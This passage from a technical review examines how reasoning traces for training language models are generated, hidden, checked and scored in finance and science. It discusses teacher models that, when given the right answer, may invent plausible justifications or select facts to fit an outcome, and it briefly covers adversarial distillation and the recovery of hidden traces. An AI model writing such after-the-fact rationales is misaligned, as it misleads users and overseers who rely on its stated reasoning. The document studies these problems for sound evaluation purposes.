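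The bond shows how this might happen. A teacher divides by 1.08, gets 102.03 and is then given the right price, 101.89. It might write that it failed to compound, which would be a useful lesson. Or it might write that the market usually deducts a small amount for liquidity, and subtract 0.14 to get the right number. Both traces pass the answer filter. The teacher has even more freedom with a credit decision, because a borrower's file usually contains some facts that favour default and others that favour repayment. Given the outcome, it can select the facts that fit and present them as if they had been decisive.

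In these self-correction traces, the model identifies its mistake because someone has given it the answer. A student trained on them may learn to write "there is an error in my calculation" where such phrases usually appear, whether or not there is an error. The accuracy gain does not rule this out. A developer could test for this by counting how often the trained model's reflections change wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones.

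This problem affects Enriched Instruction Tuning less, because a person has already supplied a method and an answer, and the teacher only fills in the gaps between the person's steps. But a reason the teacher adds may still differ from the one the person had. A dataset should therefore record for each trace whether the teacher was given the answer, a full solution or neither.

### Hidden and altered traces

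Distillation requires access to the teacher model's reasoning traces, which the leading laboratories restrict. Li and colleagues found that these laboratories' commercial services typically return a final answer with a short summary of the reasoning.

The restriction is partly meant to prevent distillation by competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes traces as a prime target for unauthorised distillation and warns that a student model can acquire the original model's capabilities without its safety measures. Traces may also reveal private information or a company's internal instructions to the model. Some distillation from closed models is authorised. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer distillation tools to business customers.

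OpenAI gave its reasons in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). It argues that traces can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes them especially valuable for training another model. Someone could use them to copy a model's cybersecurity skills without its safeguards against attacks. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the post, says that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. It also says that OpenAI attributes some of the attempts to copy its models' reasoning to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, outside researchers have shown that hidden traces are sometimes recoverable. OpenAI says it has strengthened its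 protections. It reports that attempts to recover a trace from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time in tests of GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also measured how much exact traces help a student model. It trained copies of one pre-trained model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Both students' training data included the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a normal user sees, and one student's data also included the exact traces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, after supervised fine-tuning, the student with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students had the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, OKdiario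 reports, the student trained without exact traces did better.

OpenAI concludes that protecting traces may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results also suggest that summaries can be good training material, at least for a developer who follows fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. OpenAI has a commercial interest in hiding its traces. Its results concern cybersecurity, so they may not carry over to finance or physics. The comparison measured performance, and a student trained on summaries may learn to write reasoning as incomplete as the summaries even if its answers are good.

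Even when a stronger model's traces are visible, they may have been altered to make them less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, adjust the probabilities with which a model chooses its next token, which makes its traces much less useful for training while preserving the model's performance. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, alter traces after the model has written them, to make them worse training data and to embed a watermark that can identify student models trained on them. An answer filter offers little protection against such changes if the final answers stay correct. A developer would instead have to notice that students trained on these traces do unexpectedly badly.

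Hiding or altering traces also removes one way for users to check an answer. A summary of the correct bond trace might read "discounts both payments at 4% and adds them". The same summary would fit the trace that divides by 1.08, so a user given a price of 102.03 would have to redo the calculation to find the error. Banks that must explain their decisions have a similar problem, because a summary can misrepresent a trace just as a trace can misrepresent the computation behind it. The company that runs the model can still monitor the full traces, which protects against some kinds of misconduct, but its customers have to trust that it does.

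Developers who need complete traces can use open models as teachers, as Liu and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1. The restrictions may matter less than expected, since the strongest teacher in Zhao and colleagues' comparison did not produce the best student. The choice of teacher may affect how easy the student is to monitor as well as how accurate it is, because the student can pick up the teacher's habits.

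## Generating and checking steps by program

A teacher model can write a fluent trace that contains a false step, and a filter that checks only the final answer will often miss it. A developer can avoid some of these errors by writing a program that solves the problem and prints its steps. Programs can also check traces that people and models write.

### One template, many problems

*FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) is a finance benchmark built from templates. Each template is a short Python program that draws random values, puts them into a question, calculates the answer and prints the steps. The benchmark covers 58 topics in 12 areas, from corporate finance to crypto finance. Each topic has two basic templates, two intermediate ones and one advanced one. Basic templates average about two steps, intermediate ones about three and advanced ones about four.

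One advanced template asks about compound interest on an account that receives a second deposit. The program draws the two amounts, the interest rate, the number of years and how often interest compounds. Suppose it draws $5,000 at 4% a year, compounded yearly for three years, with another $1,000 added after one year. The question asks for the total interest, and the program works it out in four steps:

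1. The rate per period is 0.04.
2. The first deposit grows to 5,000 × 1.04³ = 5,624.32.
3. The second deposit grows for two years to 1,000 × 1.04² = 1,081.60.
4. The total is 6,705.92. The investor paid in 6,000, so the interest is 705.92.

Running the program again gives a new problem that is unlikely to be in any model's pre-training data. Xie and colleagues ran each of the 290 templates ten times to get 2,900 test questions. The same code could generate 100,000 training traces, but a model would train on about 345 versions of each template.

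An unnoticed fault in a template can spoil the steps of every problem it generates. Language models helped write FinChain's 290 templates, and finance experts who reviewed them found faults in 29. Five used the wrong formula, three had mathematical errors, and most of the others had problems with units, rounding or clarity. The experts corrected these faults, but after a joint pilot on 20 templates, only one expert reviewed each of the rest.

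A template can also describe a correct calculation wrongly, because its author writes the code and the explanation separately. Two of the three templates printed in the paper do this. In the example above, the program would print step 1 as 4.00% / (100 × 1) = 0.0400. This equation is false, because 4% is 0.04, and dividing that by 100 gives 0.0004. The program still gets the right result because it stores the rate as 4. A model trained on this trace would learn the false equation.

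### Scoring the steps and the answer together

ChainEval, the measure that Xie and colleagues designed for FinChain, compares a model's solution with the program's. Software first splits the model's text into steps and takes the number that each step produces. For any pair of steps, one from each solution, it then multiplies two values. One is the similarity of their wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is 1 if their numbers differ by at most 5%, and 0 if they differ by more. A method called dynamic time warping pairs up the steps in order, even if one solution has more of them, and turns the result into an alignment score A. The final score is

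ChainEval = 0.9·A + 0.1·F,

where F is 1 if the final answer is within 5% of the correct one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model solves the deposit problem correctly in its own words, and each step has a similarity of 0.7 to the program's. If the penalty for pairing two steps is one minus their score, A is 0.7 and ChainEval is 0.73. If only the last step is wrong, A falls to 0.525 and ChainEval to 0.47. A correct solution can therefore score well below 1, which may be why the best models score around 66 out of 100 while answering more than 80% of the questions correctly.

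The 5% tolerance is too generous for checking training data. A model that fails to compound in the deposit problem gets 5,600 in step 2, 1,080 in step 3 and 680 as the final answer. All three are within 5% of the correct values, so ChainEval counts every number as a match. Xie and colleagues took the tolerance from auditing, where auditors usually treat an error below 5% of a figure such as earnings as immaterial. Scores using the 5% tolerance also agreed best with expert ratings, but only slightly better than scores using 1%. A developer filtering traces should allow only for rounding.

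The experts rated 100 answers, 20 from each of five models. ChainEval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.655 with the experts' ratings of the reasoning, compared with 0.469 for ROUGE-2, which measures overlapping word pairs. However, the experts' ratings of the reasoning and of the final answers had a correlation above 0.94, so the sample must have contained few right answers with bad reasoning, the cases where a measure of steps is most needed.

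All the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | ChainEval | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.2 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.6 | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.3 | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.3 | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.4 | 65.4% |
| Mathstral, tuned for mathematics | 59.9 | 54.0% |
| Fin-R1, tuned for finance | 58.1 | 52.8% |
| DianJin-R1-7B, tuned for finance | 52.0 | 37.7% |
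| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2 | 29.0% |

Even the leading models got noticeably more answers wrong on the advanced templates. Xie and colleagues also conclude that models tuned for finance or mathematics can substantially narrow the gap to the leaders. In their own results, however, the finance models Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B both did worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were fine-tuned from.

These low scores may reflect the design of the test more than the models' grasp of finance. The test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and relied on software to find the steps, which puts models that write long traces at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reasoning model, so its score of 29% on questions of this difficulty suggests a problem of this kind. Fin-R1 was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and may have been affected in the same way.

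### Traces from programs that search

Some problems have no formula to put into a template, but a program can search for the solution and record its steps. In 2026, more than 5,000 people took part in the Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge, a competition run by the chip company NVIDIA. Each team trained a small add-on for the same open model, which had to infer the hidden rule in puzzles without running any outside program. According to NVIDIA, the winning team, called re, generated its own puzzles, used solvers to write the traces and fine-tuned the model on them. The runner-up, vli, used a similar method.

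The solver has to record its search as well as its result. In a cryptarithm, one of the competition's puzzle types, each letter stands for a digit. A solver can report that TO + GO = OUT means 21 + 81 = 102. This is true and easy to check, but a model that learns from such traces learns to produce digits without knowing where they came from. A more useful trace would be:

> Two two-digit numbers add up to less than 200, so O is 1. Then T = 1 + 1 = 2. In the tens column, 2 + G must be at least 10, so G is 8 or 9. If G is 9, then U is 1, but O is already 1. So G is 8 and U is 0.

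One participant, StSTXion, trained a model on traces of this kind, which included candidate values, contradictions and backtracking. Another, Mayur Pawar, audited traces by running their steps and found some that had the right answer but did not show a valid way to solve the puzzle. NVIDIA recommends repairing or rejecting flawed traces before training.

The competition limited the number of tokens, so the three leading teams wrote data in compact forms, such as hexadecimal codes instead of long strings of ones and zeros. This leaves more tokens for the reasoning but makes the trace harder for a person to follow. It is unclear from the ranking how much the solver-written traces contributed, because the teams also used different puzzles, formats and training settings.

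### What a template cannot express

Templates and solvers only work for problems that a program can solve. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that FinChain lacks the varied language of real financial documents, follows US conventions and leaves out judgements about risk or market sentiment. They also edited each template so that the question contains every number the solution needs and asks for exactly one result, whereas an analyst often has to find missing numbers and decide which result matters. A template could include the assumption that a part must survive 10⁷ load cycles, but it would not explain why an engineer should choose 10⁷ over 10⁶.

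For problems like these, the traces have to come from people or models, and a program can only check them afterwards.

### Recalculating a trace about a deposit and a bond

Fin-R1's comparison of a deposit at 3.5% with a government bond at 4%, both for three years, shows what such a check can settle. The client has 500,000 yuan, and the question also asks about taxes and falling interest rates. Fin-R1's trace, as printed by Liu and colleagues, contains three calculations:

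| Quantity | Calculation | Result in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit after three years | 500,000 × 1.035³ | 554,358.94 |
| Bond after three years | 500,000 + 3 × 20,000 | 560,000.00 |
| Deposit after a 20% tax on the interest | 554,358.94 − 0.2 × 54,358.94 | 543,487.15 |

A few lines of code can confirm all three, but they cannot confirm that the client owes the tax. The trace first mentions the tax with an "if" and adds that interest on government bonds is exempt in China. By the end, the tax advantage is listed as a reason to recommend the bond. The trace cites no law, and the sums are the same whether or not the tax exists, so a reviewer would have to look up the law in force on the date of the question.

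The recommendation does not depend on the tax, because the bond is ahead by 5,641 yuan even without the tax. But the comparison has another flaw that cannot be found by recalculating. The trace compounds the interest on the deposit but leaves the bond's yearly payments of 20,000 yuan uninvested. If the client reinvests them at 3.5%, he or she ends up with 562,124.50 yuan from the bond.

Here the flaw only understates the bond's advantage, but the same method can give the wrong advice. If the deposit paid 3.9%, it would grow to 560,811, and the trace's method would rank it above the bond's 560,000. The bond would still be the better choice for a client who could reinvest the payments at more than about 1.35%. A model trained on this trace would learn a method that fails when the two rates are close, and the trace would have passed both an answer filter and a calculator check.

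The trace also includes the claim that a cut in interest rates would raise the bond's market price. This is standard finance, but the higher price does not benefit a client who keeps the bond for three years. That client would have to reinvest the payments at lower rates.

### A reward model that judges the use of tools

A search engine could find the tax law, and specialised software can check a claim about a molecule or a protein. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, collected solutions that use such tools and trained a process reward model on them. The problems come from biology, chemistry, physics and earth science, and the solutions combine reasoning with web searches and Python code. There are 17,818 traces with 86,314 steps. The researchers labelled each step as right or wrong in two stages:

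1. **Running the tool.** A step fails if its code crashes or runs for more than 300 seconds, or if its search finds nothing.
2. **Continuing from the step.** A model finishes the solution several times from that point. The step passes if enough of these attempts reach the known answer. During the attempts, a language model also judges whether the choice of tool, its inputs and the use of its output make sense.

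This procedure can label many steps with little effort, but the second stage mainly tests whether the model can still reach the right answer. For example, a step might falsely claim that a bond whose coupon is above its yield must trade below face value. If the model ignores the claim and goes on to calculate the correct price of 101.89, the step may pass. A true step may also fail if the model rarely solves the problem.

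The researchers used the finished model, Sci-PRM, to select the best of several attempts by an existing model with 8 billion parameters, and to provide the reward when they trained that model further with reinforcement learning.

| Method | BioProBench (laboratory protocols) | Mol-Instructions (proteins) | ChemBench (chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 61.0 | 37.5 | 60.1 |
| Most common of eight answers | 64.2 | 42.1 | 64.7 |
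| Attempt chosen by Sci-PRM | 66.0 | 44.2 | 66.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model for final answers | 68.7 | 40.2 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, Sci-PRM | 69.6 | 54.6 | 68.9 |

Using Sci-PRM to choose among several answers gained five to seven points over a single attempt. Taking the most common answer achieved most of that gain, and judging the steps added only about two points. In reinforcement learning, Sci-PRM beat the reward model for final answers by 14 points on the protein questions, but by only 1 and 4 points on the other two tests.

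Sci-PRM is still unreliable on steps that use tools, which it was built to judge. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct steps it accepts with the share of accepted steps that are correct, is 0.83 on steps without tools and 0.56 on steps with them. Gemini-3-Flash, a general model, also scored 0.56 on steps with tools. In a separate test on references to scientific papers, Sci-PRM caught 88% of the invented references but accepted only 54% of the real ones.

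Running the tools is more accurate. On protein questions that require tools, a model that executed the code judged 86% of steps correctly, compared with 76% for Sci-PRM. But execution took an average of 283 seconds because outside services were slow, while Sci-PRM took less than one second. This delay matters in reinforcement learning, which needs judgements on huge numbers of steps. For a single check of a fixed set of 10,000 traces, running the tools is usually practical, especially several at a time.

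### Code that runs and gives the wrong result

Successful execution does not prove that a step is right. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies models that analyse data by writing code. In one case, a model's output described the map it had saved as showing a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads. The code ran and the file existed, but the zone was missing from the map. Qiu and colleagues call this a silent error, and the reward model they tested accepted the step.

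They also found that existing reward models often made the opposite mistake, giving low scores to exploratory steps that hit an error, even though the solutions ended in the right answer. For example, a model that opens an unfamiliar file may guess a column name, get an error message and then read the correct name. Sci-PRM's labelling rule would also mark such steps as wrong, because the code crashed.

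Their own reward model, DataPRM, runs code to examine the data before it judges a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the model can learn from and 0 for one that ruins the solution. The researchers built its training set of over 7,000 examples as follows:

1. They collected files for scientific data analysis from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used a language model to write most of the questions.
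2. Another model attempted each question four times. They kept a question only if the four answers were not all the same.
3. A model made a first pass at labelling the steps and the types of error. Experts checked the reasoning behind the error types and turned them into examples.
4. A language model used those examples to give each step its final score.

No stage required a known answer, which makes the method attractive for fields where answers are scarce. The quality of the labels therefore depends on the model that assigned them, which agreed with human experts on 86 of 100 steps.

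For the main test, a large model made 16 attempts at each task, and different judges chose among them:

| Judge | Parameters | ScienceAgentBench | DABStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | – | 23.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model for mathematics | 72 billion | 20.5% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM | 32 billion | 20.5% | 34.2% |
| The model that made the attempts | 235 billion | 24.4% | 39.8% |
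| DataPRM | 4 billion | 25.6% | 40.9% |

DataPRM did best despite being by far the smallest model. Qiu and colleagues report gains of 7.21 and 11.28 points, but these appear to be measured against a single attempt. Its lead over choosing the most common answer is just under three points on both tests, which on ScienceAgentBench is two of the 78 tasks. The older reward models did worse than using no judge.

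Qiu and colleagues call running code critical. In their comparison on DABStep, it added 2.9 points when the judge chose among four attempts, but only 0.9 with 16. Running code also slows each judgement to about 25 seconds, though running several checks in parallel cut this to 3.3 seconds. A model trained by reinforcement learning with DataPRM's scores as part of the reward also did better than one rewarded for final answers alone.

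### Reward models outside mathematics

Process reward models began in mathematics, with human labels such as those in PRM800K, and most open ones still train only on mathematics. *LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models can find errors outside mathematics. The benchmark has 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. For each solution, the model being tested has to identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero.

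| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Average of the nine fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM800K-7B, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 22.3 | 27.3 | 18.7 |
| VersaPRM, trained on several fields | 51.5 | 31.0 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 48.7 | 40.8 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model | 79.8 | 61.5 | 50.3 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning before it judges | 80.1 | 67.2 | 52.1 | 58.9 |
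| Gemini-3.8-flash, reasoning before it judges | 84.4 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |

Every judge did much worse outside mathematics, and the specialised reward models lost the most. Longer solutions may explain some of the drop, because they have more steps where the first error could be. Solutions in LSR-Ben average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, the older benchmark that the mathematics scores come from. But length does not explain why general models beat specialised ones by such a wide margin in physics.

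Sun and colleagues also recorded the type of each first error, which gives a rough idea of how many a calculator could catch. Miscalculations account for 47% of first errors in chemistry but only 18% in physics and 5% in biology. In physics, 44% are logical errors and 20% are errors of knowledge. Rerunning only the arithmetic would therefore miss most of the faulty steps in physics.

The four best reward models missed 53% of the first errors overall and 67% of those that involved wrong knowledge. At the overall rate, they would miss about 13 of the 24 false steps that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics traces with right answers. The four best general models missed 27% of the first errors, but in 29% of the faulty solutions they flagged an earlier step that was correct. They missed miscalculations most often (36%), and a program can check these more reliably than any other type of error.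 Combining a general model with a calculator should therefore find more errors than using either alone.

LSR-Ben has no finance or engineering problems, so a developer in those fields needs to test these judges on problems from their own field before relying on any of them. Sun and colleagues had three people annotate each solution and paid each of them $2 per item. At that rate, annotating 400 solutions, about the number LSR-Ben has for each subject, would cost $2,400. Finance or engineering specialists would charge more. The annotators also discussed their disagreements in two rounds, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the items, mostly because the annotators still disagreed or the labels conflicted with the known answers.

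## Testing whether the trained model's steps are readable and correct

The traces a trained model writes may be harder to read or contain more errors than the ones it learned from, so a developer has to test the model's own output. ChainEval and process reward models can find some false steps, but they miss many and do not show whether a person can follow the trace.

### Who should read the traces, and what to ask them

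Readability depends on the reader. Emmons and colleagues ask whether someone with the user's language skills can follow a trace, and they judge coverage by what someone with the user's expertise would need. A loan officer is therefore a good judge of whether other loan officers can read a credit trace. Finding its false steps may take a credit specialist, but specialists are worse judges of readability because they can fill gaps in the method without noticing.

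It is better to give readers a task that depends on understanding a trace than to ask them whether it was clear. Asking is easy, but readers may give a smooth error a high rating. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes such a task for school mathematics, with language models as readers. The reader sees only a trace that stops before the answer, without the problem, and has to predict the answer it leads to. If the bond trace stops at 97.08, a reader who has followed it will add 4.81 and predict 101.89. A reader of the version that divides by 1.08 will predict 102.03. Because the task tests readability and not correctness, a developer should compare the prediction with the model's own answer, even if that answer is wrong.

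*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) has a weaker model continue a partial trace and checks whether that model succeeds. It also measures length, repetition and backtracking, and counts shorter traces as more legible. On length alone, "Discount both payments at 4%; the price is 101.89" would score as more legible than the full bond trace, so a developer who uses length should also measure coverage.

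Using language models to judge readability is cheap, but their ratings need to be compared with people's. *ReFIne* (2025) made this comparison for a model trained to state its understanding of the problem, the relevant facts and a plan before reasoning. Human annotators found its traces easier to follow than those of an ordinarily trained model on four benchmarks, which ranged from school mathematics to the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond. They also judged that 83% to 94% of its traces kept to the stated plan, in line with language models' ratings. The questions were technical, but at least some of the annotators were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The physicists in Yeadon and colleagues' study had the right expertise, but they marked errors and did not rate readability.

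Language is the easiest part of readability to check because a language-detection program can count traces in the wrong language before the developer pays any readers. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which it had trained without supervised traces, often mixed languages within a trace. For R1, the company first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable traces, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance. An illegible trace in the wrong language can still get full marks for coverage under Emmons and colleagues' standard if an expert who translates it finds every necessary step.

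### Sampling steps and counting errors

To check correctness, reviewers need questions that were not in the training data, preferably with new numbers. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three problems of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The second model may solve the next problem by completing a familiar pattern, so its traces on such problems are weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

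Reviewers can check single steps drawn at random or read whole traces. Checking single steps spreads the work over more questions, but a low error rate per step can still mean a high error rate per trace. If 2% of steps are false and the errors are independent, about a quarter of 14-step traces contain at least one false step. Reviewers also have to read the earlier steps to judge whether a sampled step follows from them. Whole traces are therefore usually the better unit, and the reviewer can stop at the first false step.

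Suppose specialists review 200 traces and get these (invented) results:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps correct | 120 | 6 | 126 |
| At least one false step | 30 | 44 | 74 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The model's accuracy is 75%, but only 60% of the traces have both correct steps and a right answer. Among traces with right answers, 80% have correct steps. Among traces with correct steps, 95% end in a right answer, compared with 41% of those with a false step. These percentages are all valid but divide by different totals, so a report has to state which total it uses. Six traces have correct steps but a wrong answer, which can happen when a model reasons correctly and then writes down a different answer, as one version of Fin-R1 did.

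If the specialists have time to read only 100 traces, they can read all 50 with wrong answers and a random 50 of the 150 with right answers. If 10 of the sampled right-answer traces have flawed reasoning, the estimate for all 150 is 30, but with a sample that small the true number could easily be 15 or 50. A developer who mainly worries about right answers with bad reasoning should therefore have the specialists read more of the right-answer traces and fewer of the others.

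Automatic checks for contradictions could serve as a first screen. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, used a classifier to flag consecutive sentences that contradict each other. Across seven models and four benchmarks, the resulting coherence score had no significant correlation with accuracy. The score may capture something accuracy misses, or it may be a poor measure of reasoning. The paper cites earlier work in which the highest correlation between checks of this type and human judgements was 0.453. A trace that fails to compound interest would probably pass, because none of its sentences contradicts the one before.

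### Building correct and incorrect traces by rule

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested both readability and correctness in one study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. To make the steps easy to check, they chose questions that come with a text containing the answer and reduced each trace to two steps. The first classifies the question, and the second quotes the facts needed to answer it.

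One question is where Morus Hasratyan worked while Haigazian University employed him, from 1965 to 1966. The trace gives the time relation as "during", followed by the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A program wrote traces like this from the datasets' labels. For the incorrect version, the program chose a wrong category and wrong facts but kept the right answer.

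The researchers used three datasets. CoTemp QA has questions about overlapping events, such as the one above, with 3,798 for training and 950 for testing. Microsoft MARCO has real queries from the search engine Bing with long passages of text (5,000 and 1,000), and Facebook bAbI has reading exercises that require combining facts or simple deduction (3,773 and 376). They fine-tuned two small students on all three datasets and a larger one, Llama-3.1-8B, on CoTemp only. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

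| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

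Surprisingly, incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. But answers alone beat correct traces in five, so traces of this kind do not help on most of these tasks. That fits the earlier evidence that chain of thought is most useful in mathematics and symbolic tasks.

Students trained on correct traces did not reliably produce correct traces themselves. On CoTemp, the two small students named the right relation in 47% and 39% of their traces, and the larger one in 60%. Training on incorrect traces lowered this to about 20% for all three. A developer who compared only final answers would have missed this difference.

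The scores for quoting facts are harder to believe. On MARCO, students trained on the wrong passages picked the right passage more often than students trained on the right ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen, 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama). Perhaps some of the "incorrect" traces contained usable passages, or the scoring was too lenient.

### What the 28% measures

Bhambri and colleagues summarise their results by saying that correct traces led to correct answers in only 28% of test problems, but they never define this figure. It could be the share of all test problems that have both a correct trace and a correct answer (60% in the invented table above), or the share of correct traces that end in a correct answer (95% in the table).

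Their detailed results do not settle the matter. They report that both the trace and the answer were correct in 2.5% of cases on MARCO and 22.6% on bAbI. They also report how often a correct trace preceded a wrong answer, and for Llama-3.2-1B on MARCO they give 94.8%. This cannot be a share of all test problems, because the model answered a third of them correctly. If it is a share of the correct traces, the results for students trained on correct traces are:

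| Dataset | Student | Right answers overall | Right answers after a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 57.2% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 48.2% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 6.9% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 5.2% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 94.5% |

These figures range from 5% to 96%, which an average would hide, and none of them is 28%. On this reading, a correct trace makes a right answer somewhat more likely on CoTemp and hardly matters on bAbI, where nearly every answer is right anyway. On MARCO it makes a right answer much less likely, which is odd enough that the scoring there again looks doubtful. Some "wrong" answers on CoTemp may also have been just incomplete, because the students' answers had higher precision than recall, meaning they left out right items more often than they added wrong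 ones.

Bhambri and colleagues also ran a chi-square test and concluded that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent. The test covers only student models trained on incorrect traces, where a link would be least expected. It also found no significant link (for Llama, the statistic was 2.93 against a threshold of 3.84), but this doesn't prove that there is none.

### A hundred readers

In the same study, the researchers tested whether the traces that train a model best are also those people find easiest to read. They fine-tuned four student models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on CoTemp questions with four types of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own, summaries of these in under 100 words, explanations written after the fact, and correct traces built by rule. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in every student except Qwen3-8B, and the rule-built traces gave the lowest.

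They then recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and split them into four groups of 25. Each group saw one type of trace, with the same five questions and answers. After each example, readers rated from 1 to 5 such things as whether they could anticipate the next steps and follow each one without confusion. They also rated how mentally demanding, laborious and frustrating the task was.

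| Trace type | Readability (average of six ratings) | Cognitive load (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Summaries of R1 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Explanations of R1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Built by rule | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The exact averages for R1 are 3.39 and 4.59. The gap between R1's traces and the rule-built ones is large, and statistical tests in the companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), make chance an unlikely explanation. Still, 3.39 is above the middle of the scale, so readers found R1's traces tiring but not unintelligible. (Both papers call the individual ratings medians, but a value like 3.48 cannot be the median of 125 whole numbers. They are probably means.)

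The traces differ in more than readability, so these ratings do not establish a trade-off between readability and accuracy. R1's trace goes through a person's jobs one by one and compares the dates. The rule-built trace is short and correct, but it only names the relation and quotes the fact that gives the answer, leaving out the comparison that the student model has to learn. Missing steps may therefore explain the lower accuracy, as they did when Wang and colleagues deleted steps at random.

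The ratings also measure readers' impressions. Readers gave rule-built traces 4.86 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, although a program had composed them from the dataset's labels. Two of the questions were labelled "faithfulness", but they asked about gaps and about agreement with the given facts. Readers could not have known whether the steps produced the answer, so checking that requires a different kind of test.

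It's also unclear how far the result applies to finance or physics. Most of the readers had a university degree, but they were judging questions about who held which job when. Anyone can check such an answer against a list of dates, so a long trace is mostly a burden. A physicist reviewing a derivation may want to see the approach the model tried and rejected, and might find a 100-word summary useless. But specialists are also busy, so they might prefer the summary. Repeating the study with, say, 25 credit analysts per group and real loan questions would be fairly cheap compared with commissioning traces.

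### Training on the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence on corrupted traces in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search program, which logged every cell it considered. A checker can replay such a log and reject it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or jumping to a non-adjacent cell.

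For the corrupted version, the researchers paired each maze and its correct path with the log of a different maze. They trained on 500,000 mazes that were either Wilson mazes, which have no loops, or mazes with randomly placed walls. They also tested the models on cave-like mazes, which were in neither training set.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths, familiar type | Valid traces among these | Correct paths, caves |
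|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

Models trained on logs swapped in from the wrong maze were as accurate as models trained on the right logs, and sometimes far more accurate. A model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it has learned the steps. Correct training data still matters when the steps themselves need to be correct, because the table shows that models trained on it produced valid traces most of the time, while models trained on swapped logs never did.

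Training data is more likely to contain a few bad traces than only bad ones, and the mix is worse for accuracy. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a set of 50,000, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the swapped share grew. They conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. This may be because a model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but not traces that are usually informative.

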